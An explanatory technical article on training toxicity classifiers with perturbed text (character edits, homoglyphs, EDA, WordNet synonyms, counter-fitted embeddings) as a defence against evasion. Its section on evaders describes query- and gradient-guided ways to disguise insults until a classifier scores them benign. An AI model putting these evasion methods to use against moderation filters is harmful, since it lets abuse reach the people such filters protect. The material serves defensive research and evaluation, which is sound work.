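# Training toxicity classifiers on perturbed text: character swaps, synonyms and embedding neighbours as a defence against evasion

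## How toxicity classifiers are evaded, and what training on altered text is meant to do

A toxicity classifier is a model that labels text as toxic (abusive, hateful or threatening) or not. News sites and social networks use these classifiers to filter comments because there are too many for moderators to read. Some people evade the filter by altering abusive text so that readers still recognise it as toxic but the classifier does not. The changes are often small, such as a swapped letter, a stray space or a near-synonym in place of an insult. One defence is to make similar changes to copies of the training comments, give each copy the same label as its original, and train the classifier on both.

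The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would probably drive other people out of the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Classifiers for hate speech or cyberbullying use narrower definitions but work in much the same way.

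### From comment to decision

*HABERTOR* (2020), which presents a hate speech detector, defines its classifier as a function that maps a sequence of words to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text is hate speech. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) built a typical classifier in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*. A tokeniser splits the comment into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of learned numbers) for each. A neural network processes the vectors in order and computes new ones that take account of the neighbouring tokens. The model then pools these into a single vector for the whole comment, and a small final network reduces that vector to one number. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts this number to a score between 0 and 1. Classifiers based on BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, replace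 the middle steps with BERT's own layers and compute the score from one summary vector.

Turning the score into a decision requires a threshold. Kurita and colleagues chose the one that gave the best results on their training set. Coral, whose comment software serves news organisations, set its default at 0.8. If a comment scores above that, Coral warns the commenter and lets them rewrite it; if the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator. A reply in a GitHub thread suggests starting at 0.7 and adjusting for how many errors one can tolerate. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) lists example scores from Detoxify, another widely used classifier. "Catch them and throw them all in prison" got 0.51 and "Time to boycott Amazon" got 0.10, so both would pass at a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8.

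The meaning of the score is disputed. According to an explanation quoted in the same thread, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading for Perspective, whose scores they found to match neither severity nor agreement among annotators. The dispute doesn't affect evasion, which depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls.

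The model learns its scores from comments that people have labelled. Two collections recur in the experiments. The Jigsaw Wikipedia comments, released for a public competition in 2018, include about 159,000 training and 64,000 test comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.5% of them toxic. Crowd workers labelled them for toxicity in general and for specific kinds, such as threats and insults. Researchers also use the name Jigsaw for larger sets, such as the 1.48 million training texts in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024), so results under that name are not always comparable. The Davidson tweets are 24,802 messages from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), collected by searching Twitter for terms from a hate speech lexicon. Crowd workers judged about 5% of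 them hate speech, 76% offensive but not hateful, and 16.6% neither.

Searching by keyword fills the toxic part of the data with a limited set of words, and a model trained on that data can do well by spotting them. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls this lexical bias and attributes it to keyword sampling together with missing context. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) also reports that detectors often rely on whether certain swear words or identity terms are present. The errors include both false positives and false negatives. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, while the hateful tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled harmless tended to contain no slurs or curse words.

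In ordinary text, though, individual words are good evidence of toxicity, and a model that ignored them would be less accurate. Kurita and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, on a separate collection of about 1.8 million comments. The words most strongly linked to toxicity were, in order, "idiot", "idiots", "stupidity", "stupid" and "idiotic". If a score depends so heavily on one word, hiding that word may be enough to evade the classifier.

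### How a misspelling hides a word

Most current classifiers use subword tokenisation, which splits text into words and word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. An algorithm builds this vocabulary from a large body of text, selecting entries mainly by frequency, so common words get their own entries and rarer ones have to be assembled from pieces (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). Each entry has a number that points to a vector.

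In "You are an idiot", the insult is a common word, so it presumably has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary and a vector that training has tied firmly to toxicity. If two letters are swapped to give "You are an idoit", the misspelled word has no entry, and BERT's tokeniser splits it into pieces. It takes the longest piece that fits the start of the word, then the longest that fits what remains, and might end up with "id" and "oit", though the actual split depends on the vocabulary. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) documents a real case in which "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", was split into "nat", "ue" and "e". A person reads "idoit" as "idiot" almost without noticing the error, but the model receives two fragments that rarely appeared in the toxic comments it was trained on, and it never uses the vector for "idiot".

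Altering text can lower toxicity scores sharply. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington changed "idiot" to "idiiot" in an example comment from Perspective's own website, and the toxicity score fell from 84% to 20%, as Newswise reported. Jigsaw has retrained the model since, but newer classifiers can still be vulnerable to character changes. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) deleted 15% of the characters in a test on 3,000 tweets, and the F1 score (defined below) of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, dropped by 21.32 points to 76.17%. Most evaders would not want to damage their own message that much, so this figure is closer to a stress test than to a forecast.

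The evidence on whether subwords make models more vulnerable to altered text is mixed. *HABERTOR* recommends them for handling deliberately misspelled abuse, because fragments carry more information than a blank "unknown word". *Noisy Text Data* found that BERT did even worse on misspelled text when whole words or short character strings replaced its usual pieces, but the comparison was hardly fair because BERT had never seen those units during its original training. Altıntaş and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. A model that takes raw bytes as input and one with an unconventional subword method were both substantially more robust to altered text than the standard subword models. They also point out that a misspelling can get its own entry if it is frequent enough in the tokeniser's training text, as "teh" may be on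 the web.

Labelled datasets contain few disguised insults. Kurita and colleagues observe that the people who wrote the comments in their datasets faced no toxicity filter and so had no reason to disguise anything. A classifier trained on such comments is not exposed to disguised insults until after deployment. Adding perturbed copies to the training data is an attempt to supply the missing examples in advance.

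### What the evader knows

*Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports deliberate misspelling among the methods abusers use to evade filters, although its example ("To bad u couldn't box the hell out") reads more like careless typing. How well such attempts work depends partly on what the evader can learn about the classifier.

Ordinary users can't see the model, but they notice which posts disappear, or get a warning like Coral's, and guess which word was responsible. Public datasets with toxicity labels can help them guess more accurately. Kurita and colleagues simulated this kind of evader with their list of toxic words. They garbled the listed words in each test comment and appended harmless text copied from the same comment. The perturbations were model-agnostic, meaning that they were made without consulting the classifiers under attack. They reduced the share of toxic Jigsaw comments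 that the BERT classifier caught from 91% to about 60%.

Other evaders can submit texts and read the scores, as with a public scoring service. Bespalov and colleagues show how to exploit this with a program that blanks out each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the score moves. It then alters the words in that order, checking the score after each change, until the classifier returns "benign" or the program reaches its limit on changes. This took about 48 queries per comment on their Jigsaw data.

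An evader who has the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, can rank every word in one calculation, without blanking any. The calculation produces a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each word's vector. Anyone can get the weights of an openly published classifier by downloading it.

*Adv-BERT* (2020) gives an idea of how much the extra knowledge helps an attacker, though on a different task, classifying sentences as positive or negative in opinion. BERT's accuracy was 92.9% on unaltered sentences. It fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly chosen word, and to 69.0% with one typo in the word with the largest gradient. The advantage of using gradients had disappeared by seven typos. With ten, random typos did far more harm, reducing accuracy to 39.3%, compared with 53.0% for typos placed by gradient. For toxicity, the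 gap is probably narrower even with one typo, because an attacker can guess without a gradient that a word like "idiot" matters most.

### The training objective

Let *x* be a training comment, *y* its label (1 for toxic, 0 for not) and *f* the classifier. A loss *L* measures how far the score *f*(*x*) lies from the label. Ordinary training looks for the *f* with the lowest average loss. Training on altered text adds a second term for a perturbed copy *x′*:

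$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \lambda\, L(f(x'),\,y)\,\big]$$

The weight λ sets how much the altered copies count. When λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training, and as λ grows, the fit to unaltered comments matters less. Experimenters who add altered copies to the training set are setting λ implicitly. Adding one copy per comment amounts to λ = 1, and adding copies of a random tenth of the comments amounts to about 0.1.

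Suppose the classifier gives "You are an idiot" a toxicity score of 0.9 and the misspelled copy "You are an idoit" a score of 0.2. The usual logarithmic loss for a toxic text is −ln of its score, so the loss is 0.11 for the original and 1.61 for the copy. When the two losses are weighted equally (λ = 1), the copy contributes about 94% of the total, and the next update to the classifier's weights will mainly raise the copy's score.

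Everything else depends on where *x′* comes from. In random augmentation a procedure picks the edit without consulting *f*. It may scramble letters or draw a synonym from a dictionary, and it can produce all the copies before training begins. In adversarial training the copy depends on the classifier, because an attack looks for alterations that *f* gets wrong. The strictest version uses the worst case, with *S*(*x*) standing for all the alterations one allows:

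$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'),\,y)\,\Big]$$

A sentence has too many possible alterations to try them all, so in practice an attack stops once it finds one that fools the model. Bespalov and colleagues first train a classifier on the original comments, then attack it using a share of them, add the altered comments to the training data and resume training. These altered comments take more computation to produce than random alterations, at dozens of queries each, and they target the weaknesses the classifier had when the attack ran, before further training changed it.

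The literature does not keep the terms "adversarial training" and "augmentation" distinct. Kurita and colleagues call their defence adversarial training, although they generate the noise without using the model they want to harden. In the terms used here, it is augmentation with model-agnostic perturbations, aimed at a list of toxic words. They acknowledge that the defender has to guess which words and which edits the evader will choose. Worse, the same letter swap breaks different words into quite different subwords, so the altered copies may contain no general pattern for the model to learn. A classifier trained on "idoit" may learn only that spelling and still miss "mroon".

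Both formulas use the same *y* for the original and the copy, which assumes that the altered text still deserves its old label. This assumption is called label preservation, and it clearly holds for "idoit". Replacing whole words is riskier. Bespalov and colleagues print a tweet in which a substitution turned a crude complaint about a band's concerts into a remark about "some wild arena tour". A classifier trained on that copy with an "offensive" label would learn that "wild" is offensive. Misspellings can also change the correct label when they produce a real word. Kurita and colleagues give the example of "duck", which is a common disguise for profanity but also a bird. Several researchers have used human raters to check whether copies keep their labels.

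### Measuring the gain and the cost

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high. Clean performance is any of these scores measured on unaltered test texts. The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged toxic texts that the classifier labels benign after the attack alters them.

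The last definition can mislead because its denominator excludes toxic comments the classifier had already missed. Suppose a test set has 1,000 toxic comments and classifier A flags 900 of them, a recall of 0.90. If an attack succeeds on 60% of those 900, 540 get through and 360 are still caught, so recall under attack is 0.36. Classifier B in the table has a much lower attack success rate but also catches 360 under attack, because it flagged fewer comments to begin with.

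| Classifier | Toxic comments | Flagged before the attack | Attack success rate | Still flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 60% | 360 |
| B | 1,000 | 600 | 40% | 360 |

B's position is plausible. The main Jigsaw classifier of Bespalov and colleagues flagged only 59.76% of the toxic test comments before any attack. They also report a recall of 0.794 for it, but that is a macro-average, the mean of its recall on toxic comments and on benign ones, which are far easier to classify correctly.

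A hardened classifier needs a fresh test. If developers add the 540 comments that got past A to its training set and the new model flags 500 of them, this mostly shows that it has learned those 540 comments. In a re-attack, the tester runs the attack again on the hardened model and lets it search for new alterations, as a persistent evader would. Bespalov and colleagues do this. Many evaluations instead apply the edits used in training to new comments, which tests the model only against an evader who never adapts. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, acknowledges this limitation in its test of a related defence, a program that undoes disguised spellings before the classifier reads them. Three of the six attacks in the test were the same transforms the developers had used to make training copies, so *Baszta* calls the measurement "a partly closed loop".

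Recall on toxic texts can also mislead, even when the retrained model is attacked again, because a classifier that flags every comment has a recall of 1 and no attack on it can succeed. Training on perturbed copies can make a model flag more comments, including harmless ones. Kurita and colleagues tested one model that had first learned to restore garbled words from their context. After further training on noised comments, its recall on clean Jigsaw comments rose from 0.894 to 0.912, but its F1 fell from 0.677 to 0.651. These figures imply that precision fell from about 0.54 to 0.51. For every 1,000 toxic comments in the test set, the model caught 18 more and wrongly flagged roughly 140 more harmless ones.

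Part of the shift may come from the threshold, which the researchers chose by F1 on the training set. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.973 to 0.968 on unaltered text. AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn toxic comment scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so the model had become no better at telling the two apart. It caught more toxic comments because it flagged more comments overall.

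## Character swaps and rule-based edits

The easiest way to make perturbed copies is to apply a few fixed edits at random places in the training comments, without using the classifier. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, dates the first attempts at this in machine translation to 2018, when Belinkov and Bisk, among others, added swapped letters and keyboard errors to the data.

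*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced an open-source Python library that automates such edits, mainly for attacking language models. An attack has four parts: a transformation that proposes edits, constraints that rule some of them out, a goal function that checks whether the model now gets the text wrong, and a search method that selects what to try next. Augmentation needs only the transformation and the constraints, so it works with any classifier, or before one exists. According to TextAttack's *Command-Line Usage*, the user supplies a file of labelled texts and gets back a file of altered copies with the same labels. The latest release, version 0.3.11 (August 2026), includes a ready-made augmenter for character edits, others for word-level rules, one that substitutes WordNet synonyms and one that substitutes embedding neighbours.

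### How the character augmenter works

The program first calculates how many words to alter. According to TextAttack's *Augmenter Class*, it multiplies the number of words in the text by a share that the user sets, 10% by default, and rounds down, but always alters at least one word. At the default setting, it therefore alters one word in any comment of fewer than 20 words, such as the 13-word comment "Sam, you are an idiot and all 30 people in Boston know it."

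TextAttack's character augmenter then skips stop words, which are common words such as "you", "are" and "and", and never alters the same word twice. That leaves "Sam", "idiot", "30", "people", "Boston" and "know". The program applies each of its four letter operations once to each of these words, at a random position, and picks one of the resulting sentences (up to 24) at random. If the text needs more than one altered word, the program repeats this step on the chosen sentence. It makes one copy per comment by default, and starts each further copy from the original.

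With six eligible words, the chance that the edit falls on "idiot" is about one in six, so most copies misspell a harmless word and leave the insult unchanged. The odds are similar in longer comments. In a comment of 100 words, half of them stop words, the program alters 10 of the 50 eligible words, so a given insult has a one-in-five chance of being altered.

Making five copies of each comment raises the chance that at least one disguises "idiot" to about 60%. Raising the share of words to alter to 50% also improves the odds, but the program then alters all six eligible words in the example, and the comment becomes hard to read. A TextAttack tutorial uses the 50% setting, with letter deletions and keyboard errors, on "What I cannot create, I do not understand." One of the copies is "Wha I annot crate, I do not unerstand," where a random deletion has turned "create" into another real word,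 "crate".

For toxicity, it may be better to choose deliberately which words to edit, as Kurita and colleagues did when they garbled only the words on their list of toxic terms. The ready-made augmenter has no such list, but the library accepts custom constraints, so a developer could write one that limits the edits to known insults. The defence would then depend on the list of insults.

The table shows what each letter operation does when the edit falls on the insult, and how many different spellings of "idiot" it can produce. The last two rows show operations that Morris and colleagues describe but the ready-made character augmenter leaves out. A user can combine them with the others.

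| Operation | Example | Spellings of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent letters | Sam, you are an idoit and all 30 people in Boston know it. | 4 |
| Delete a letter | Sam, you are an idot and all 30 people in Boston know it. | 5 |
| Substitute a letter | Sam, you are an idiat and all 30 people in Boston know it. | 125 |
| Insert a letter | Sam, you are an idieot and all 30 people in Boston know it. | 151 |
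| Substitute a neighbouring key | Sam, you are an idior and all 30 people in Boston know it. | 26, all among the 125 |
| Substitute a homoglyph | Sam, you are an idiοt and all 30 people in Boston know it. | depends on the list of lookalikes |

People find some character swaps easier to read than others, and the first and last letters of a word seem to matter most. TextAttack's *Word Swap by Neighboring Character Swap* has separate settings to keep the first and last letters in place, both off by default. With both on, the only possible swaps of "idiot" are "iidot" and "idoit".

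Keyboard-neighbour substitution imitates the errors of someone typing too fast. TextAttack's map of neighbouring keys lists five for "i", seven for "d", four for "o" and five for "t", so replacing one letter of "idiot" gives 5 + 7 + 5 + 4 + 5 = 26 possible misspellings. These are a reasonable model of accidental errors, but someone who misspells on purpose has no reason to stay near the right key and may prefer a character that looks like the original, such as the zero in "idi0t".

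A homoglyph is a character that looks like another, such as the Greek omicron that replaces the "o" in "idiοt" in the last row of the table. The word looks the same to a reader, but the computer stores a different character, so the tokeniser can't match the word to its usual entry. TextAttack's homoglyph operation follows *Bad Characters*, a 2021 paper by Boucher and colleagues. Training on homoglyphs is probably less necessary than training on other misspellings, because a program with a table of lookalikes can often restore the ordinary letters before the classifier processes the comment. Such a table can't correct a misspelling like "idiat", where one ordinary letter replaces another.

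### Why the copies cannot cover every spelling

The counts in the table are easy to check. A five-letter word has four pairs of adjacent letters to swap and five letters to delete. Each letter can be replaced by any of 25 others, giving 125 substitutions. An inserted letter can go in six places, before, between or after the existing letters, which gives 6 × 26 = 156 possibilities. Five of these are duplicates, because inserting a copy of a letter before or after it produces the same spelling. That leaves 151 insertions, for a total of 4 + 5 + 125 + 151 = 285 spellings one edit away.

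TextAttack can't produce all of them because its *Word Swap by Random Character Insertion* always puts the new letter before an existing one, so it never adds a letter after the final "t". This reduces the possible insertions from 151 to 126 (again counting only lower-case letters).

It also samples the spellings unevenly. When the edit falls on "idiot", each of the four operations is about equally likely, but there are only four possible swaps and more than a hundred substitutions. "Idoit" therefore appears in about 1 in 16 of these copies, and "idiat" in about 1 in 520.

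Suppose that 1,000 training comments contain "idiot", that each gets one edited copy, and that the edit changes the insult in one copy out of six. The training set then gains about 167 misspellings of the word. They will almost certainly include all nine swaps and deletions, most of them many times over, but only about 70 of the 276 substitutions and insertions. The other 200 or so spellings never appear in training. A rarer insult might occur in only 20 comments and get three or four misspellings in all.

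More copies would cover the remaining one-edit spellings, but evaders can make two edits. Replacing two letters of "idiot" allows 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 spellings. Four of these are the adjacent swaps in the table, and the copies include none of the others because TextAttack's rules prevent it from altering a word twice. The count of 285 one-edit spellings also excludes digits, punctuation and spaces. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on altered prompts, using random deletions and insertions much like TextAttack's. It also adds repeated characters, changes of case, stray punctuation and leetspeak, which replaces letters with lookalike digits and symbols.

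The defence can work only if the classifier generalises from the misspellings in its training data to others. Many misspellings of a word share a fragment, which might help. An edit near the end of "idiot" leaves "idi" at the start, although the tokeniser won't always split the variants in the same place. The surrounding words might help too, since a garbled word after "you are an" is quite likely to be an insult. But a classifier that relies on this context may also flag "you are an agnel", a misspelled compliment. Developers can reduce the risk by misspelling benign comments too. If only the toxic ones had misspelled copies, the classifier could learn to treat any misspelling as a sign of toxicity.

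Morris and colleagues report a small experiment relevant to generalisation, although it concerned opinions in film reviews rather than toxicity. They trained a neural network on 3,000 sentences and attacked it with DeepWordBug, which makes the same four kinds of letter edit as the character augmenter but queries the model to find the words that matter most. Accuracy fell from 77.30% on unaltered sentences to 23.46% under attack. They then retrained the network on attacked sentences, and the library regenerated these at intervals to match the model's current weaknesses. After 75 passes through the data, accuracy under a fresh DeepWordBug attack was 44.74%.

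Against a different letter attack, which also uses keyboard errors and limits the number of words it alters, accuracy barely changed, from 59.01% to 58.28%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the retrained network, because its accuracy on unaltered sentences had dropped to 73.16%. This attack therefore lowered its accuracy by about 15 points instead of 18, but the network still classified no more of the attacked sentences correctly than before. Part of the drop on unaltered text may come from the library's method, which replaces the original sentences with attacked ones instead of adding them. The network also took whole words as input, so it could not use fragments that different misspellings share, and a subword model might generalise better.

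### Easy Data Augmentation

Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, proposed four random edits under the name Easy Data Augmentation. They wanted to improve classifiers that had little training data and did not have evasion in mind, but EDA has become a standard point of comparison in work on hate speech and toxicity. For each copy, the program picks one of the four operations at random:

- Synonym replacement picks *n* words that are not stop words and replaces each with a random synonym from WordNet, a lexical database of English.
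- Random insertion takes a synonym of a random word in the sentence and puts it at a random position, *n* times.
- Random swap exchanges the positions of two random words, *n* times.
- Random deletion removes each word with probability *p*.

Some later papers mistakenly describe these operations as acting on characters. Wei and Zou define all four on words, and none of them can produce "idoit". The confusion may come partly from software that adapts the method. For example, the *random swap* component of Keras, a library for building neural networks, cites Wei and Zou's paper but accepts text that the user has split into either words or characters.

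The number of edits grows with the length of the sentence, because a long sentence can absorb more changes before its meaning is lost. Wei and Zou set

$$n = \alpha l,$$

where *l* is the number of words and α the share to change, and they use *p* = α for deletion. At α = 0.1, the example sentence gets 1.3 edits, or one after rounding down. For a training set of 500 sentences they recommend α = 0.05 and 16 copies of each sentence; for 2,000 sentences, α = 0.05 and 8 copies; and for 5,000 or more, α = 0.1 and 4 copies. TextAttack's version of EDA has the last of these settings as its default and makes one copy with each operation.

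These settings come from experiments with two kinds of small neural network on five tasks, including review and question classification. Random deletion gave the largest gains when α was low, but did severe harm when it removed up to half the words. Random swaps helped less when α was above 0.2. EDA raised average accuracy across the tasks by 3.0 percentage points with 500 training sentences and by 0.8 with the full datasets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pre-trained models such as BERT, and most current toxicity classifiers are more like BERT than the networks in these experiments.

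*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) used EDA to make 30,000 new texts from 1,000 examples, or 30 copies of each, although Wei and Zou's figures suggest between 8 and 16 for a set of that size. Making many copies can also produce duplicates, for instance when a word has no synonym or a second swap undoes the first. *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) describes a revised version of EDA that prevents them.

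Deletion is the most doubtful operation for toxic comments. If it removes "idiot" from the example, the copy reads "Sam, you are an and all 30 people in Boston know it" but keeps the label "toxic". At *p* = 0.1, this happens in one in ten deletion copies. With TextAttack's version, it happens in one in six, because that version skips stop words and deletes one of the six eligible words.

*Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020), which applied EDA to toxic comments, argues that deleting words at random keeps a model from memorising particular patterns in a small dataset and forces it to use other features. This may help a defender when a comment is long and hostile, since the classifier learns to recognise the hostility without the word it relies on most. In a short comment, the insult may be the only toxic part, and deleting it leaves the copy mislabelled. Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) similarly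 argue in *AEDA* that deletion misleads the model by removing information. Their alternative keeps every word, including any insult, and inserts only punctuation marks, as in "Sam, you are ; an idiot and all 30 people in Boston know it". It outperformed EDA on all five of their datasets.

Wei and Zou checked whether their altered copies kept the right labels. They trained a network to tell pros from cons in product reviews, ran original and altered test sentences through it, and plotted the resulting vectors. The copies lay close to their originals, and Wei and Zou took this as evidence that most labels were still correct. But the plot shows how the network represents the sentences, and a person might judge them differently. A network that relies on a few strong words will place a copy near its original whenever those words remain, however much the rest of the sentence has changed.

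### Names, places, numbers and contractions

TextAttack's CheckList augmenter is based on a method for testing language models from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). One of its tests, the invariance test, makes a change to the text that should not affect the model's answer and counts how often the answer changes anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues ran this test on tweets about airlines, with models that classify opinions as positive, negative or neutral. Replacing one place name with another changed the answer of Google's commercial service in 20.8% of cases and that of a RoBERTa model in 6.4%. Replacing people's names changed their answers in 15.1% and 2.4% of cases, respectively.

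TextAttack's CheckList augmenter replaces names, places and numbers in training texts, shortens phrases such as "you are" to "you're", and expands contractions. In TextAttack's tutorial, it changes a sentence about flying to Japan for 500 dollars into one about flying to Oman for 373. Unlike the character augmenter, it is allowed to change stop words, because most contractions consist of them. It leaves out the original CheckList's typo test, which swaps neighbouring letters.

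The next table shows the example sentence after EDA's operations and the CheckList edits, with one edit per row. The sentence has no contractions to expand.

| Operation | Altered copy |
|---|---|
| Synonym replacement (EDA) | Sam, you are an idiot and all 30 citizenry in Boston know it. |
| Random insertion (EDA) | Sam, you are an idiot citizenry and all 30 people in Boston know it. |
| Random swap (EDA) | Sam, you are an people and all 30 idiot in Boston know it. |
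| Random deletion (EDA) | Sam, you are an idiot and all 30 in Boston know it. |
| Contraction (CheckList) | Sam, you're an idiot and all 30 people in Boston know it. |
| Name (CheckList) | Erin, you are an idiot and all 30 people in Boston know it. |
| Place (CheckList) | Sam, you are an idiot and all 30 people in Denver know it. |
| Number (CheckList) | Sam, you are an idiot and all 47 people in Boston know it. |

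"Idiot" remains in every row. With EDA that is partly luck, because synonym replacement could have changed it to "moron". The CheckList edits can't change it. They train the classifier to give the same answer whatever Sam's name is and wherever the 30 people live, which helps if a name or place happens to occur mostly in abusive training comments. The same approach could help with the identity terms that cause false positives. Ribeiro and colleagues' software includes lists of words for nationality, religion, gender and sexuality, but TextAttack's augmenter has no operation for swapping them.

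None of this prepares a classifier for a disguised insult. The copy with "you're" will probably score about as high as the original, so its loss is low and training on it changes the classifier little. Any change may even make the classifier worse at catching disguised insults, because all the toxic copies contain "idiot" spelled correctly, and the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to rely more on that word.

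## WordNet synonyms and embedding neighbours

Someone who can't post "idiot" may write "moron" instead of misspelling the word. To prepare a classifier for this, developers replace words in copies of the training comments with words of similar meaning. They can take the substitutes from a dictionary, a table of word vectors, or a language model that fills in blanks. All three methods are automatic and often produce a word that means something else.

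### Synonym sets in WordNet

WordNet groups English words into synonym sets, one for each meaning. "Idiot" belongs to a single set, which also includes "moron", "imbecile", "half-wit" and the less useful "changeling". A program that replaces "idiot" with a random member of its set will usually produce another insult.

Most common words have several meanings, so they belong to several WordNet synonym sets. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "recommend" in the film review "I highly recommend it". There it means expressing a good opinion, and its only WordNet synonym in that sense is "commend". When it means pushing for something, its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate", which don't fit the review. Programs that use WordNet typically choose from the synonyms for all of a word's meanings without checking which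 meaning it has in the sentence. This can turn "all 30 people in Boston" into "all 30 citizenry in Boston". WordNet has no synonym for "people" as the plural of "person", so any replacement has to come from another meaning, such as the citizens of a country.

TextAttack's WordNet augmenter doesn't check whether a substitute fits the sentence. In a TextAttack tutorial, it changed "I'd love to go to Japan but the tickets are 500 dollars" to "I'd bang to plump to Nihon but the tickets are 500 clam". In another copy, it replaced "500" with "D", the Roman numeral. The tutorial let the program alter 40% of the words, four times the default, but most of these substitutes would be just as odd if they were the only change. Several of the other replacements for "love" were vulgar words for sex. If a developer perturbs benign comments as well as toxic ones, copies like these will train the classifier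 to treat vulgar words as harmless.

Chiang and Lee measured how often a WordNet substitute has the wrong meaning. They examined 4,140 texts that PWWS, a WordNet-based attack, had altered to fool a BERT classifier of news topics. Of the 26,600 substitutes, 20.2% were synonyms for the original word's meaning in the sentence, 75.4% were synonyms for another of its meanings, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word. Random augmentation might do somewhat better, because an attack selects words that mislead the classifier, and words with the wrong meaning are more likely to mislead it. The figures also depend on a program that guessed each word's meaning, and such programs make mistakes.

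Slang causes a different problem. If WordNet has no entry for an insult, the program replaces other words instead, so the classifier learns nothing new about the insult. A word listed only under its older meanings is worse, because the program may replace it with a synonym for the wrong meaning. WordNet's noun entries for "troll" cover the monster, a fishing lure and a type of song also known as a "round", but not a person who provokes others online. "You are a troll" could therefore become "You are a round" and keep its "toxic" label.

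### Why antonyms are neighbours

Word vectors provide substitutes without a dictionary. Programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe learn a vector for each word from large amounts of text and give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

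Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The same calculation works for word vectors, which often have 300 numbers each. A word's nearest neighbours are the words with the most similar vectors, and an augmenter draws its substitutes from these.

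However, words with opposite meanings often occur in the same contexts. "Stupid" and "clever" both fit in "That was a ___ thing to say", so embeddings learned only from context may not separate them well. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east". If an augmenter replaced "stupid" with "clever" in the sentence above, the copy would be a compliment still labelled "toxic".

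### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues' counter-fitting method adjusts trained word vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It defines the distance between two words as *d* = 1 − cos, where cos is the cosine similarity of their vectors, and searches for new vectors **v′** that minimise the sum of three loss terms.

The antonym cost pushes the words in each pair on the antonym list *A* apart until their vectors are at right angles:

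$$AR = \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(\mathbf{v}'_u, \mathbf{v}'_w)\big)$$

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.7. The penalty falls to zero when the distance reaches 1 and stays there if the words move further apart.

The synonym cost is the distance between the words in each pair on the synonym list *S*, so it reaches zero only when their vectors point in the same direction:

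$$SA = \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(\mathbf{v}'_u, \mathbf{v}'_w)$$

These two costs alone could scatter words that are on neither list. The preservation cost prevents this by penalising any word *i* that moves further from its original neighbours *N*(*i*), the words within a distance of 0.2 in the old vectors **v**:

$$VSP = \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\; d(\mathbf{v}'_i, \mathbf{v}'_j) - d(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j)\big)$$

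Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three loss terms equal weight. They took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and antonyms from both PPDB and WordNet. This yielded 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 common words from film subtitles. The adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

| Word | Nearest GloVe neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
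|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

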